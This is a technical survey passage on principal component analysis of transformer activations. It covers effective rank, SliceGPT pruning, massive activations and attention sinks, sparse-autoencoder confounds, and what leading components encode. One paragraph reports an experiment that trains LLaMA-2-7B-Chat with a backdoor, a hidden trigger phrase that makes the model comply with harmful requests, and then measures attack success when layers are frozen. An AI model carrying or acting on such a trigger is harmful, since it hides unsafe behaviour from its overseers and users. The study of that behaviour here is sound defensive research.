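| 70M | 11 to 46 | 0.45 ± 0.78 (R² 0.25) | 112 to 975 | 0.88 ± 0.49 (R² 0.76) |
| 130M | 14 to 53 | 0.60 ± 0.41 (R² 0.68) | 135 to 1,257 | 1.07 ± 0.29 (R² 0.93) |
| 250M | 20 to 80 | 0.41 ± 0.67 (R² 0.27) | 221 to 1,777 | 0.87 ± 0.35 (R² 0.86) |

The entropy-based rank grew almost in proportion to layer width, while the participation ratio grew much more slowly. Because the entropy-based rank is sensitive to low-variance components, Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds minor components. Neither measure shows whether those components carry useful information.

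All three intervals for the participation ratio's exponent include 1, so no single fit rules out proportional growth. Two also include 0, so those fits don't rule out no growth either. The agreement across the three sizes is more persuasive than the fitted exponents. In each size, making the layer eight times wider multiplied the entropy-based rank by eight or nine and the participation ratio by about four.

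The width study suggests that returns diminish beyond about 2.67 to 4 times the residual width, judging by an index that combines the two measures. However, the results at individual widths are too irregular to support precise design advice. In the 250M model, the index dropped from 117 at twice the residual width to 49 at 2.67 times, then reached 153 at eight times.

Jha and Reagen compare the whole spectrum with a power law in which the kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k^α. They put α at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for LLaMA activations. With 3,072 dimensions and α = 1.2, PC1 would hold 22% of the variance and the top tenth of the components would hold 87%.

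The participation ratio does not always grow slowly with width. In *NerVE*'s Pre-LN GPT-2 models, it grew roughly in proportion to width, from 292 to 1,822 over the same eightfold range. The absolute values differ even more. At a width of 3,072, the median was 1,002 in the GPT-2 model and 25 in the LLaMA-style model with 130 million parameters. The GPT-2 model had plain layers and trained on Python code, while the LLaMA-style model had gated layers and trained on web text. Either difference could matter, and a few massive activations could also lower a participation ratio. The model family alone probably does not explain the difference in growth, because the width study also found slow growth in its own GPT-2 models, though only up to three times the residual width.

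### From small models to large ones

Researchers who train small models from scratch can change only the optimizer or the placement of normalization, and so test whether that choice causes a change in the spectrum. This is difficult with released models, which differ from each other in many ways at once. The nonlinearity spread variance under several optimizers, and even in an image model without attention, so this finding has a reasonable chance of holding in large language models.

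The specific numbers may not carry over to current models. Most of the LLaMA-style models were trained on 2.2 billion tokens, while current models are trained on trillions. The widest hidden layer in either study had 6,144 neurons, less than half the width in Llama 3 8B. Extrapolating from a power law fitted to eight noisy points over an eightfold range is unreliable, and even the ordering of Pre-LN and Mix-LN reverses between 70 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

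### Spectra of released models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of activations in several released models, using 10 million activation vectors for each site. MLP outputs had an effective rank of around 90% of the available dimensions, compared with about 60% for attention outputs. The MLP rank was lower in the last two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In middle layers of other models, it was 703 out of 768 in GPT-2 and 3,558 out of 4,096 in Qwen3-8B on Chinese text, but only 1,485 out of 2,560 in Qwen3-4B.

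This does not necessarily contradict the results from the small models, where a few components held most of the variance, because Wang and colleagues measured the MLP output rather than the hidden activations and calculated effective rank from singular values. They also left out vectors of extreme length, because these can inflate the variance along a few directions.

Effective rank depends heavily on the formula used. For a 4,096-dimensional spectrum in which the kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k^0.7, the effective rank is 90% of the width by the singular-value formula and 48% by the eigenvalue formula. The participation ratio is 11% of the width. Activations described as "close to full rank" can therefore still have quite unevenly spread variance.

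Wang and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on any rank formula. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much setting the MLP output to zero damaged the model's predictions, and how much of that damage was repaired by using a version of the output rebuilt from only its leading components. Repairing over 99% of the damage took 95.3% of the dimensions for the MLP output, compared with 39.1% for the attention output. They also plot the effective rank of the hidden activations by layer for the released models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but do not list the values.

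### Compressing models with PCA

When variance is spread unevenly across components, one possible way to shrink a model is to drop the components with the least variance. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) does this for the normalized residual stream at the input to each attention and feed-forward layer. It applies PCA to the MLP's input but not to its hidden activations, so slicing does not reduce the number of neurons.

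The method works because RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. If a model uses LayerNorm, Ashkboos and colleagues first absorb its other parts into the neighbouring weights. They run sample text through the model and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX, without subtracting the mean. Next they rotate the weight matrices so that each coordinate of the residual stream is one component, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Finally, they delete the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. Because each layer needs its own rotation, they add a small matrix to the residual connection to convert between rotations.

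Ashkboos and colleagues found that deleting only a few of the smallest columns without the rotation raised perplexity into the thousands. With the rotation, removing 25% of the coordinates raised perplexity from 9.33 to 9.68 in OPT 66B, from 3.32 to 4.60 in Llama-2 70B, and from 5.47 to 7.24 in Llama-2 7B. They link the larger increases in Llama-2 to the spectra at the MLP inputs, which they compared in OPT 6.7B and Llama-2 7B. The Llama-2 eigenvalues were closer together, with no small group of components standing out, so the method could discard less without a large rise in perplexity.

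They also tried removing the same fraction of variance from every layer instead of the same number of coordinates. This helped OPT slightly but raised the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 6.84 to 7.63 at about the same total reduction. The same amount of variance evidently mattered more in some layers than in others. Computing the eigenvectors in single rather than double precision raised the perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 5.42 to 8.75 when 30% of the coordinates were removed.

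*IrekoGPT* (2026) builds on the same projection to make models that users can cut to different sizes after training. PCA suits this because its solutions are nested, so the best 1,000 directions for rebuilding the activations are also the first 1,000 of the best 2,000.

### What eigenvalues leave out

The rotation in SliceGPT also shows that a spectrum doesn't determine what the components represent. Rotating a layer's activations by Q rotates the components too, but the new covariance matrix, QΣQᵀ, has the same eigenvalues as Σ. Two layers could both have eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 while PC1 separates code from prose in one and follows token position in the other. Their participation ratio, entropy-based rank and early enrichment would be identical.

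## The mean and the first component

In many trained language models, a very large PC1 in the residual stream mostly separates a few tokens with enormous vectors from the rest, and has little to do with the content of the text. Feed-forward layers create these vectors, so the vectors also matter for PCA of MLP activations.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B and recorded the residual stream at a middle layer. At most four of about 40,000 numbers were extreme. The largest was about 2,000, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They count an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

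In LLaMA2-7B, these values always appeared in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they appeared only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of". The values hardly depended on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

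The model depends on these values but not on how they vary across inputs. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The massive activations therefore act like a bias term, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input.

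Earlier researchers had observed parts of this pattern. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few "rogue dimensions" in GPT-2, with values up to 3,000, dominated measures of similarity between token vectors. Others studied anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to concentrate along a few directions. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features, entries with large values at many tokens. Massive activations, by contrast, occur at very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these entries held massive activations.

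### How a feed-forward layer writes them

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced the extreme values to the hidden activations of a single MLP. In Llama-3-8B, they first appear between the expansion and the contraction in the second of 32 blocks, then pass through the MLP output into the residual stream.

To test how much this layer matters, Oh and colleagues zeroed the W_gate and W_up rows of the five neurons with the largest values at the beginning-of-text marker. This changed about 0.0005% of the model's parameters but raised average perplexity on three text collections from 8.2 to 122.7. Keeping only those five neurons and zeroing all the other rows of the two matrices raised it less, to 21.0.

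Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the cause one step further back, to the MLP input, in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. In Llama-3.2-1B, entry 894 of that input was 8.8 at the first token of a random sequence, while every other entry stayed below 2 in absolute value. The MLP output could then contain values of about 400. They also tested the layer on vectors of random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in entry 894, but not when it was in the other entries they tried.

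The gated design explains how a moderate input becomes a huge output. Suppose one input entry has a large value x, and let g_j and u_j be the weights that connect it to neuron j in W_gate and W_up. Both expanded vectors then grow in proportion to x. SiLU, the nonlinearity in these layers, passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The hidden activation is therefore approximately

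a_j ≈ x² g_j u_j if x g_j is positive, and 0 otherwise

The MLP output is the sum of the columns of W_down, weighted by these activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, one column has 99.98% of the squared weight in this limit, and most of that column's norm comes from a few entries. In the other five models that Mao and colleagues tested, two or three columns with similar shapes share the weight.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also derived a quadratic form in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, but they assumed that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at the affected tokens. This was approximately true in LLaMA2-7B, the model they examined most closely, but not in the other five models that Mao and colleagues studied.

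Sun, Canziani and colleagues also traced the massive activations to the end of the network. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, which carries them forward until late blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward layer of the second block adds them and that of the last block cancels them. The blocks in between typically change the affected entries by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

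### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention even though it carries little meaning. Massive activations help produce sinks through normalization. When two entries of a vector are enormous, dividing the vector by its length shrinks the other entries almost to zero, so the normalized vector is nearly the same in every text.

The attention layer scores each later token's match with this nearly constant vector higher than its matches with ordinary tokens, so most of the attention goes to the sink. The layer also copies nearly constant content from the sink, so a head that attends to it adds almost the same vector whatever the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with explicit constants in its attention layers to do this job. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

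*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that sinks appear in the layers after massive activations begin. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the link by removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the beginning-of-text marker in LLaMA3 8B. The marker's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the share of attention heads with a sink at the marker fell from at least 85% to zero. Other studies of Llama 3 models find that the second block writes the massive activation, so either the layer numbering differs or the first layer prepares the input that triggers the second.

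Massive activations are probably not the only cause of sinks. When Mao and colleagues pushed entry 894 to strongly negative values, the massive activations disappeared, but the first token's average share of attention in the next block fell only from 0.89 to about 0.46. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization, and the sinks remained.

### Why a few tokens dominate the covariance

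Variance depends on squared distances, so a few very long vectors can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a version of this for the uncentred activations of one text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value s₁ then satisfies

s₁² ≥ M + αR

Here α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The bound holds because projecting every vector onto the first token's direction gives squared lengths that add up to M + αR, and the best direction must give at least as large a sum. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 127 others, the best direction accounts for at least 98.7% of the total squared length, even when α is zero.

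Centring does not solve the problem, because only some of the tokens are extreme. Suppose a fraction q of the tokens lies at a distance L from the rest. The gap between the two groups contributes

q(1 − q)L²

to the variance. If 1% of tokens lie 100 units away and the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, the gap contributes 99 and PC1 holds about 99% of the variance. If every token carried the same extreme values, q would be 1 and the contribution would be zero, since subtracting the mean would remove them entirely.

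Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured the effect with centred PCA in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. At the middle block of each of ten models, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, its share was 10% after the first block, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth, then fell to 6% after the final normalization. In three untrained copies of the model, it was about 4% to 5% throughout. This fits *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), which reports that massive activations are absent at initialization and develop during training.

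Delisle and Tan then refitted the PCA without the first position of each text.

| Model, residual stream | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without a beginning-of-text marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and the standard Llama setup, almost all of PC1's dominance comes from the first position. In Pythia and Qwen, later tokens are extreme too. The Llama result without the start-of-text marker suggests that routinely dropping the first token may not be enough, because the massive activations probably move to other tokens. In Mistral-7B, Oh and colleagues saw this kind of movement. The first full stop had massive activations until they placed a marker at the start of the text.

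Filtering by vector length is more reliable than filtering by position. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan dropped tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. This removed only 0.8% of the tokens, but PC1's share at an early layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result.

None of these shares can be assumed to hold for MLP activations. In the layer that writes the massive activations, the MLP output contains the same extreme values, so its PC1 probably resembles that of the residual stream. At the hidden site of that layer in Llama-3.2-1B, PC1 could lie almost entirely along one neuron's axis. Most middle feed-forward layers add comparatively little to the affected entries, so a dominant PC1 in the residual stream there can be left over from a much earlier layer. The measurements by Oh, Mao and Sun and their colleagues show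 where the extreme values occur, but they are magnitudes rather than variance shares. The near-full effective ranks for MLP outputs in the previous section do not rule out a dominant PC1, because that study left out vectors of extreme length.

### What PC1 carries

In Pythia-1.4B, the residual stream's PC1 coordinate correlated almost perfectly with the length of the vector (above 0.999). Delisle and Tan also trained simple classifiers to recognize sentiment, news topic and emotion from the residual stream in eight models. In GPT-2, the average accuracy was 80.0% with or without PC1, and 38.2% with PC1 alone. The other models showed the same pattern, so PC1 contained almost no information that these tasks needed.

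PC1 is still important to the computation. Delisle and Tan replaced its value at every token, first with the overall average and then with the average for that token's position in the text. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
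| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2 and Llama depend on PC1 being large at the right position but hardly use any other variation along it. Position explains less in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen, as expected if some of the extreme tokens come later in the text.

Another intervention took the direction of PC1 from the middle of the residual stream and removed it from the output of an earlier MLP layer. This raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91 in the second block of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.58 to 10.11 in the fourth block of Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Putting the original PC1 value back at the middle layer did not repair the damage, presumably because the layers in between had already run without their attention sinks. In GPT-2, however, removing PC1 from either of the two layers tested barely changed the loss.

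### What a high reconstruction score can hide

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance its reconstructions explain. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the error splits into two parts:

total error = w × (error along PC1) + (1 − w) × (error elsewhere)

Each error is the fraction of the relevant variance that the reconstruction misses. If the autoencoder reconstructs PC1 perfectly, the first term disappears, and the error outside PC1 is 1/(1 − w) times the total error. If w is 90%, a total error of 1% means a 10% error outside PC1.

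In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in the residual stream but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The total error was about 890 times smaller than the error outside PC1. Reconstructing PC1 alone would explain about 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2, the total error was 0.4% and the error outside PC1 was 14%.

The participation ratio has a similar weakness, since it cannot exceed 1/w². With w at 97%, the ratio is at most 1.06, however many dimensions the remaining activations use.

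PC1 also made the autoencoders' results depend on the random seed. An autoencoder can rebuild one strong direction from a single aligned feature, or from several partly aligned features whose other parts cancel. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that differed only in seed and ranked the learned features by how much removing each one raised the prediction loss. In the worst-affected models, only about 5% to 10% of the top 50 features had a close match in another run, compared with roughly half of all features.

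They then subtracted each vector's projection on PC1, trained the autoencoder on what remained, and added the exact PC1 part back to the reconstruction. In the models where the top features had been less reproducible than average, the matching rate among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell in every model tested, by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructions also did 44% less damage to its predictions.

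Accuracy improved mostly because more features were free to represent other directions. At tokens with massive activations, a standard autoencoder in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen used about 63 of its 64 active features for directions partly aligned with PC1. Part of the gain came from the extra number that stores the PC1 coordinate. When Delisle and Tan offset this by reducing the autoencoder to 63 active features, 99% of the improvement remained in Qwen and 68% to 80% remained in three other models.

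Separating PC1 did not make the whole set of features more reproducible, and automated descriptions of the top features became less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Removing further components brought little benefit. In a smaller test on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the matching rate from 4% to 86%, and the rate stayed between 74% and 90% with up to 50 components removed.

Discarding the extreme tokens during training is a worse remedy if the autoencoder must later handle all tokens. A GPT-2 autoencoder trained without them reconstructed them so badly that the model's loss with its reconstructions was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard autoencoder.

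### When the mean and PC1 coincide

Without centring, the top direction can be the mean's direction instead of PC1, because directions are ranked by their variance plus the square of the mean's projection onto them. Suppose PC1 has a variance of 4, PC2 has a variance of 1, and the mean points along PC2. If the mean has length 10, the totals are 4 for PC1 and 101 for PC2, so the mean's direction comes first. If the mean has length 1, the totals are 4 and 2, so PC1 still comes first.

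Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, reported that the average of a sentence's token vectors points in almost the same direction as their first principal component. They compared the two using last-layer vectors from 4,000 sentences in each of three datasets. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged about 0.999 in BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformer models.

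Their derivation shows why the first component points along the average token vector. They centred the data by subtracting from each token's vector the average of its own entries, which leaves the average across tokens in place. They then assumed that every pair of token vectors has roughly the same positive dot product. In that case the first component weights all tokens equally, and an equally weighted sum of the token vectors points along their average. If they had subtracted the average token vector, as standard PCA does, that sum would be zero.

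The result did not hold in all of their simulations. The cosine was 0.999 with random means between −1 and 1 in each dimension and standard deviations of up to 1. It fell to about 0.15 when the standard deviations could reach 10, and to about 0.16 when all the means were zero. The near-identity also held in the last few layers of untrained models, so it need not reflect learning, unlike the dominant PC1 that Delisle and Tan found after proper centring.

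Even with proper centring, massive activations can align PC1 with the mean. Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between the two in Pythia-1.4B's residual stream. A few extreme tokens pull the mean towards themselves and also create the largest deviations from it. In the earlier example, the 1% of tokens that lie 100 units away shift the mean by one unit, as much as the typical spread of the ordinary tokens.

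This overlap affects methods that remove both directions. A cosine of 0.949 means that about 90% of PC1's squared length lies along the mean, so removing the mean direction first also removes most of PC1. If a method instead subtracts both projections at once, the double subtraction described earlier leaves an error almost as long as the mean direction. The overlap may be smaller for the MLP outputs used in unlearning, and computing one dot product would check this.

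Sondej and Yang remove the mean separately. This matters because centred PCA cannot find a direction that all tokens share equally, since there is no variance along it. Every token still has a large projection on that direction, so a weight change that acts along it affects every text.

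## What the leading components encode

When massive activations dominate PC1, the next components can look tiny. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that PC2 holds only 0.74% of the total variance in Pythia-160M's residual stream after the fifth block. But that is 11% of the variance outside PC1, so PC2 may still describe a substantial part of how ordinary tokens differ. Researchers have linked leading components to response format, word length and token position, among other properties. The evidence for these links ranges from plots alone to experiments that changed the model's behaviour.

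### How researchers interpret a component

A vector's score on a component is its coordinate along that component, (x − μ)·v. The simplest way to interpret a component is to sort many texts by score and read the ones at both ends, because the component may contrast two properties instead of measuring one.

Language models now do much of this interpretation. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini describe what the three samples on which a direction was most active had in common. The model then used its description to predict the direction's activity on six new samples, and the correlation between the predicted and true values was the direction's interpretability score. A high score is weak evidence of learning, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such metrics fail to separate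 trained models from random ones.

If the texts already have labels, a researcher can instead check which component's scores track them. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a procedure for finding a direction that separates two languages. It takes each sentence's hidden state at the last token, computes 150 components per layer, and picks the one with the largest Cohen's d, the gap between the two languages' average scores divided by the scores' typical spread. The selected component need not be a leading one. Picking the largest of 150 values also inflates d. With 100 sentences per language, the largest d would typically be about 0.4 even if no component were related to language.

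Another method, often called the logit lens, multiplies the component by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the component would promote if it reached the output unchanged. For a component of the hidden MLP activations, the method first multiplies by W_down.

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) multiplied the top ten components in three models by the unembedding matrix W_U, looking for directions related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Because W_U was applied directly, the components must have been as wide as the residual stream and were not directions in the hidden activations. One end promoted analytical words such as "rationale" and "formally". The other end promoted words of agreement such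 as "indeed" and "sure", along with rare programming tokens that had no clear connection to agreement. Every direction has some highest-scoring tokens, so a few sensible words in a list can easily be a coincidence.

None of these methods shows that the model uses the component. Reading texts and matching labels describe which inputs go with a high score, but later layers might ignore that direction completely. The vocabulary projection concerns outputs, but it skips every layer in between. To test use, a researcher has to change the component while the model is running and see what happens. Removing it means replacing each vector x with

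x′ = x − ((x − μ)·v) v

which sets every score to the average. Steering adds a multiple of v instead.

Removing a component can show that it matters without showing what it represents, as when PC1 consists of massive activations. A good test of what a component represents therefore measures a specific change and compares it with the effect of removing other directions of similar size.

### Response format in a chat model

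*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on removing leading components. It studthe residual stream of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat using only the last token of each prompt, which excludes the first token, where massive activations would otherwise dominate PC1.

They began by looking for layers where the representation changes abruptly. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. If X and Y hold the centred activations from the two layers, with one row per input, then

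CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, similarity to neighbouring layers dipped between the 8th and 14th layers on every dataset, and changed little after the 15th.

To find which components were responsible, Liu and colleagues compared the subspace spanned by the top k components in each layer with those of nearby layers. PC1 was nearly the same from layer to layer. The top-three subspace changed sharply at layers 4 and 12, roughly following the CKA curve, but the top-ten subspace did not show this pattern. The rank correlation between the top-three curve and CKA was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets and 0.41 on a fifth. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it was at least 0.88 on all five.

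The formula for CKA makes a result like this likely. Its numerator can be written as a sum over pairs of components, one from each layer:

‖XᵀY‖² = sum over i and j of s_i² t_j² c_ij²

Here s_i and t_j are the singular values of X and Y, and c_ij is the correlation between the inputs' scores on the two components. Squared singular values are proportional to eigenvalues, so if two components each have a tenth of their matrix's leading eigenvalue, the pair gets a hundredth of the leading pair's weight. CKA therefore depends mostly on the leading components, whatever they encode.

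The removal experiment gives better evidence of what the components represent. Liu and colleagues removed the leading components at the 12th layer while the model answered questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Without PC1, the model dropped its usual introductory wording ("Sure! Here is...") and answered directly. The content stayed the same in 87% of responses. In a further breakdown, 62% of responses had changes to the template, 21% had other rephrasing and 17% were identical. These figures add up to 100%, so they probably cover only the responses whose content stayed the same.

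Removing the top three components instead made the model write a rationale for each option and judge whether it was valid. Removing the top ten changed little more than the phrasing, and the rationales gradually got worse as more were removed. The same removals at other layers, such as the 6th or 20th, did not affect the final answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that PC1 mainly controls the response format, and that PC2 and PC3 help the model summarize its reasoning into a conclusion.

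The evidence for PC1 is fairly good, because it combines an intervention, a count over many responses and a comparison with other layers. The evidence for PC2 and PC3 is much weaker, because it comes from a case study and the 87% figure doesn't apply to it. Liu and colleagues removed PC2 and PC3 only together with PC1, so the change could depend on losing all three. Removing only PC2 and PC3, and counting the results, would help to settle this. Going through the options one by one is arguably a matter of format too.

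In the same paper, Liu and colleagues report that the layers with abrupt changes also matter most in fine-tuning. To measure this, they restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers of a fine-tuned model and recorded how much the loss rose. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between this rise and the similarity to neighbouring layers was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets. Four other chat models also had negative correlations, from −0.51 to −0.97. In the base model, before chat training, the correlation was between −0.31 and 0.15.

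They also trained models on a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Training every layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gave an attack success rate of 35%, as judged by GPT-4. Freezing the five layers with the largest shifts reduced this to 9%, while freezing the five with the smallest shifts reduced it to 18%. These experiments froze whole layers, so they do not show that the top three components were responsible for the difference.

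### Word length, position and layer type

Leading components often reflect simple properties of the text that a researcher did not set out to study. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for geometric patterns such as parallelograms. If a model represents "capital of" as a single direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern. The parallelograms were poor in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 0.

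When Li and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between paired words' activations, PC1 mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. Word length was one reason the shape was distorted, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. This PC1 may not match the PC1 of the activations themselves, because subtracting one word's activations from the other's removes anything the two share.

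Li and colleagues then used linear discriminant analysis, which, unlike PCA, needs labelled groups. It finds directions that separate the groups widely relative to the spread within each one. Projecting onto those directions produced much clearer clusters and parallelograms. The semantic relationships were already present, but the direction of greatest variance did not show them.

Token position is another common influence. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) averaged residual-stream vectors across texts and middle layers to get one vector per position. In GPT-2, plotting any two of the top six components against each other showed an orderly curve, which they connect to the known helical shape of the model's position embeddings. In LLaMA-7B, the first few components showed the pattern, but later ones formed a cloud. Averaging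 over texts removed most other sources of variation, so nearly all that remained was due to position. The plots therefore show the shape of the position signal, but not how large it is among ordinary activations.

Ning and colleagues also pooled the outputs of attention and MLP layers, recorded before the model added them to the residual stream. They dropped the first token of each text and used only the middle blocks, 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA-7B. (They call the GPT-2 model Large but describe 12 blocks, which matches the small version.) In a plot of the two leading components, the attention and MLP outputs occupied separate regions. The separation remained after they scaled every vector to length one, so it was not just a difference in vector length.

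This result shows that MLP outputs differ from attention outputs, but not how MLP outputs vary among themselves. When the two are pooled, a constant difference between their averages is enough to separate them. Ning and colleagues also left the data uncentred, so the leading directions can include the overall mean. They averaged over texts before plotting, which shrinks the spread within each group, though UMAP, a nonlinear method for visualising high-dimensional data, gave a similar separation without the averaging. A PCA of MLP outputs alone, centred within each layer, would exclude the difference between attention and MLP outputs.

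### Separate factors in small transformers

In a real language model, nobody knows the full list of properties that the activations should represent. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences with a known structure. Five independent random processes ran in parallel. At each step, three produced one of three symbols and two produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a start marker. The transformers received only each token's number, which did not indicate that the token had five parts.

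To predict well, the model has to track the hidden state of each of the five processes. Each state is a three-dimensional vector, normalized so that only two dimensions are free. Tracking the five states separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every joint combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In a four-layer model with a 120-entry residual stream, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end. A larger model with 480 entries, more than enough for the joint representation, gave similar results.

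The number of components suggests that the model tracks the processes separately, but it doesn't indicate that each component belongs to one process. To find the subspace for each of the five processes, Shai and colleagues let that process vary, held the other four fixed, and ran PCA on the resulting activations. The five groups of components needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly. During training, the first two components of each group became nearly orthogonal to those of the other groups.

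These separate groups came from five different analyses, each of which required knowing the processes in advance. A single PCA of ordinary activations could have mixed the processes together, even with the same underlying subspaces. More directly, a single decomposition of the token embeddings, which come before any transformer block, had about 12 sizeable singular values, and successive components sorted the tokens by the symbols of individual processes. This is the expected number, since the three processes with three symbols need two dimensions each and the two with four symbols need three each (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12).

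Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones, so the processes could not be tracked separately without losing information. The models still went through a stage with about 10 dimensions early in training, and at higher noise levels they later expanded into more. These results all come from the residual streams or embeddings of models far smaller than current ones, and natural text may not divide so neatly into independent processes.

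### Why one component can mix several features

A feature here means a property that the model represents as a direction, such as whether the text is in French. PCA can fail to recover features even in a very simple case. Suppose there are two, with directions f₁ and f₂ of length one at an angle of 60 degrees. Each activation is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂

where a₁ and a₂ are independent and have a variance of 1. The covariance matrix is then Σ = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ. The dot product of the two directions is cos 60° = 0.5, so

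Σ(f₁ + f₂) = 1.5 (f₁ + f₂)

Σ(f₁ − f₂) = 0.5 (f₁ − f₂)

PC1, with an eigenvalue of 1.5, points along the sum of the two features and explains 75% of the variance. PC2, with an eigenvalue of 0.5, points along their difference, so neither component corresponds to a single feature.

If f₁ stands for French and f₂ for legal writing, the texts with the highest PC1 scores will tend to be French legal documents, and someone reading them could easily conclude that the model has a feature for French law. Removing PC1 would not necessarily correct this mistake. PC1 lies 30 degrees from each feature, so removing it removes cos² 30° = 75% of each feature's squared length, and the model would get worse at both French and legal writing.

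PCA can also fail to separate orthogonal features. If f₁ and f₂ are at right angles and have equal variance, every direction in their plane is an eigenvector, so the two that PCA returns depend on sampling noise. PCA recovers the two features only if they are orthogonal, uncorrelated and different in variance. Liu and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat were nearly identical, so they compared subspaces between layers. The similar eigenvalues are another reason to treat their PC2 and PC3 as a pair.

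Many interpretability researchers believe that models store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is known as superposition. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and this can work if only a few features are active at once, because the directions then rarely interfere with each other. PCA's components are always at right angles. With more features than dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be, so PCA cannot give each feature its own component.

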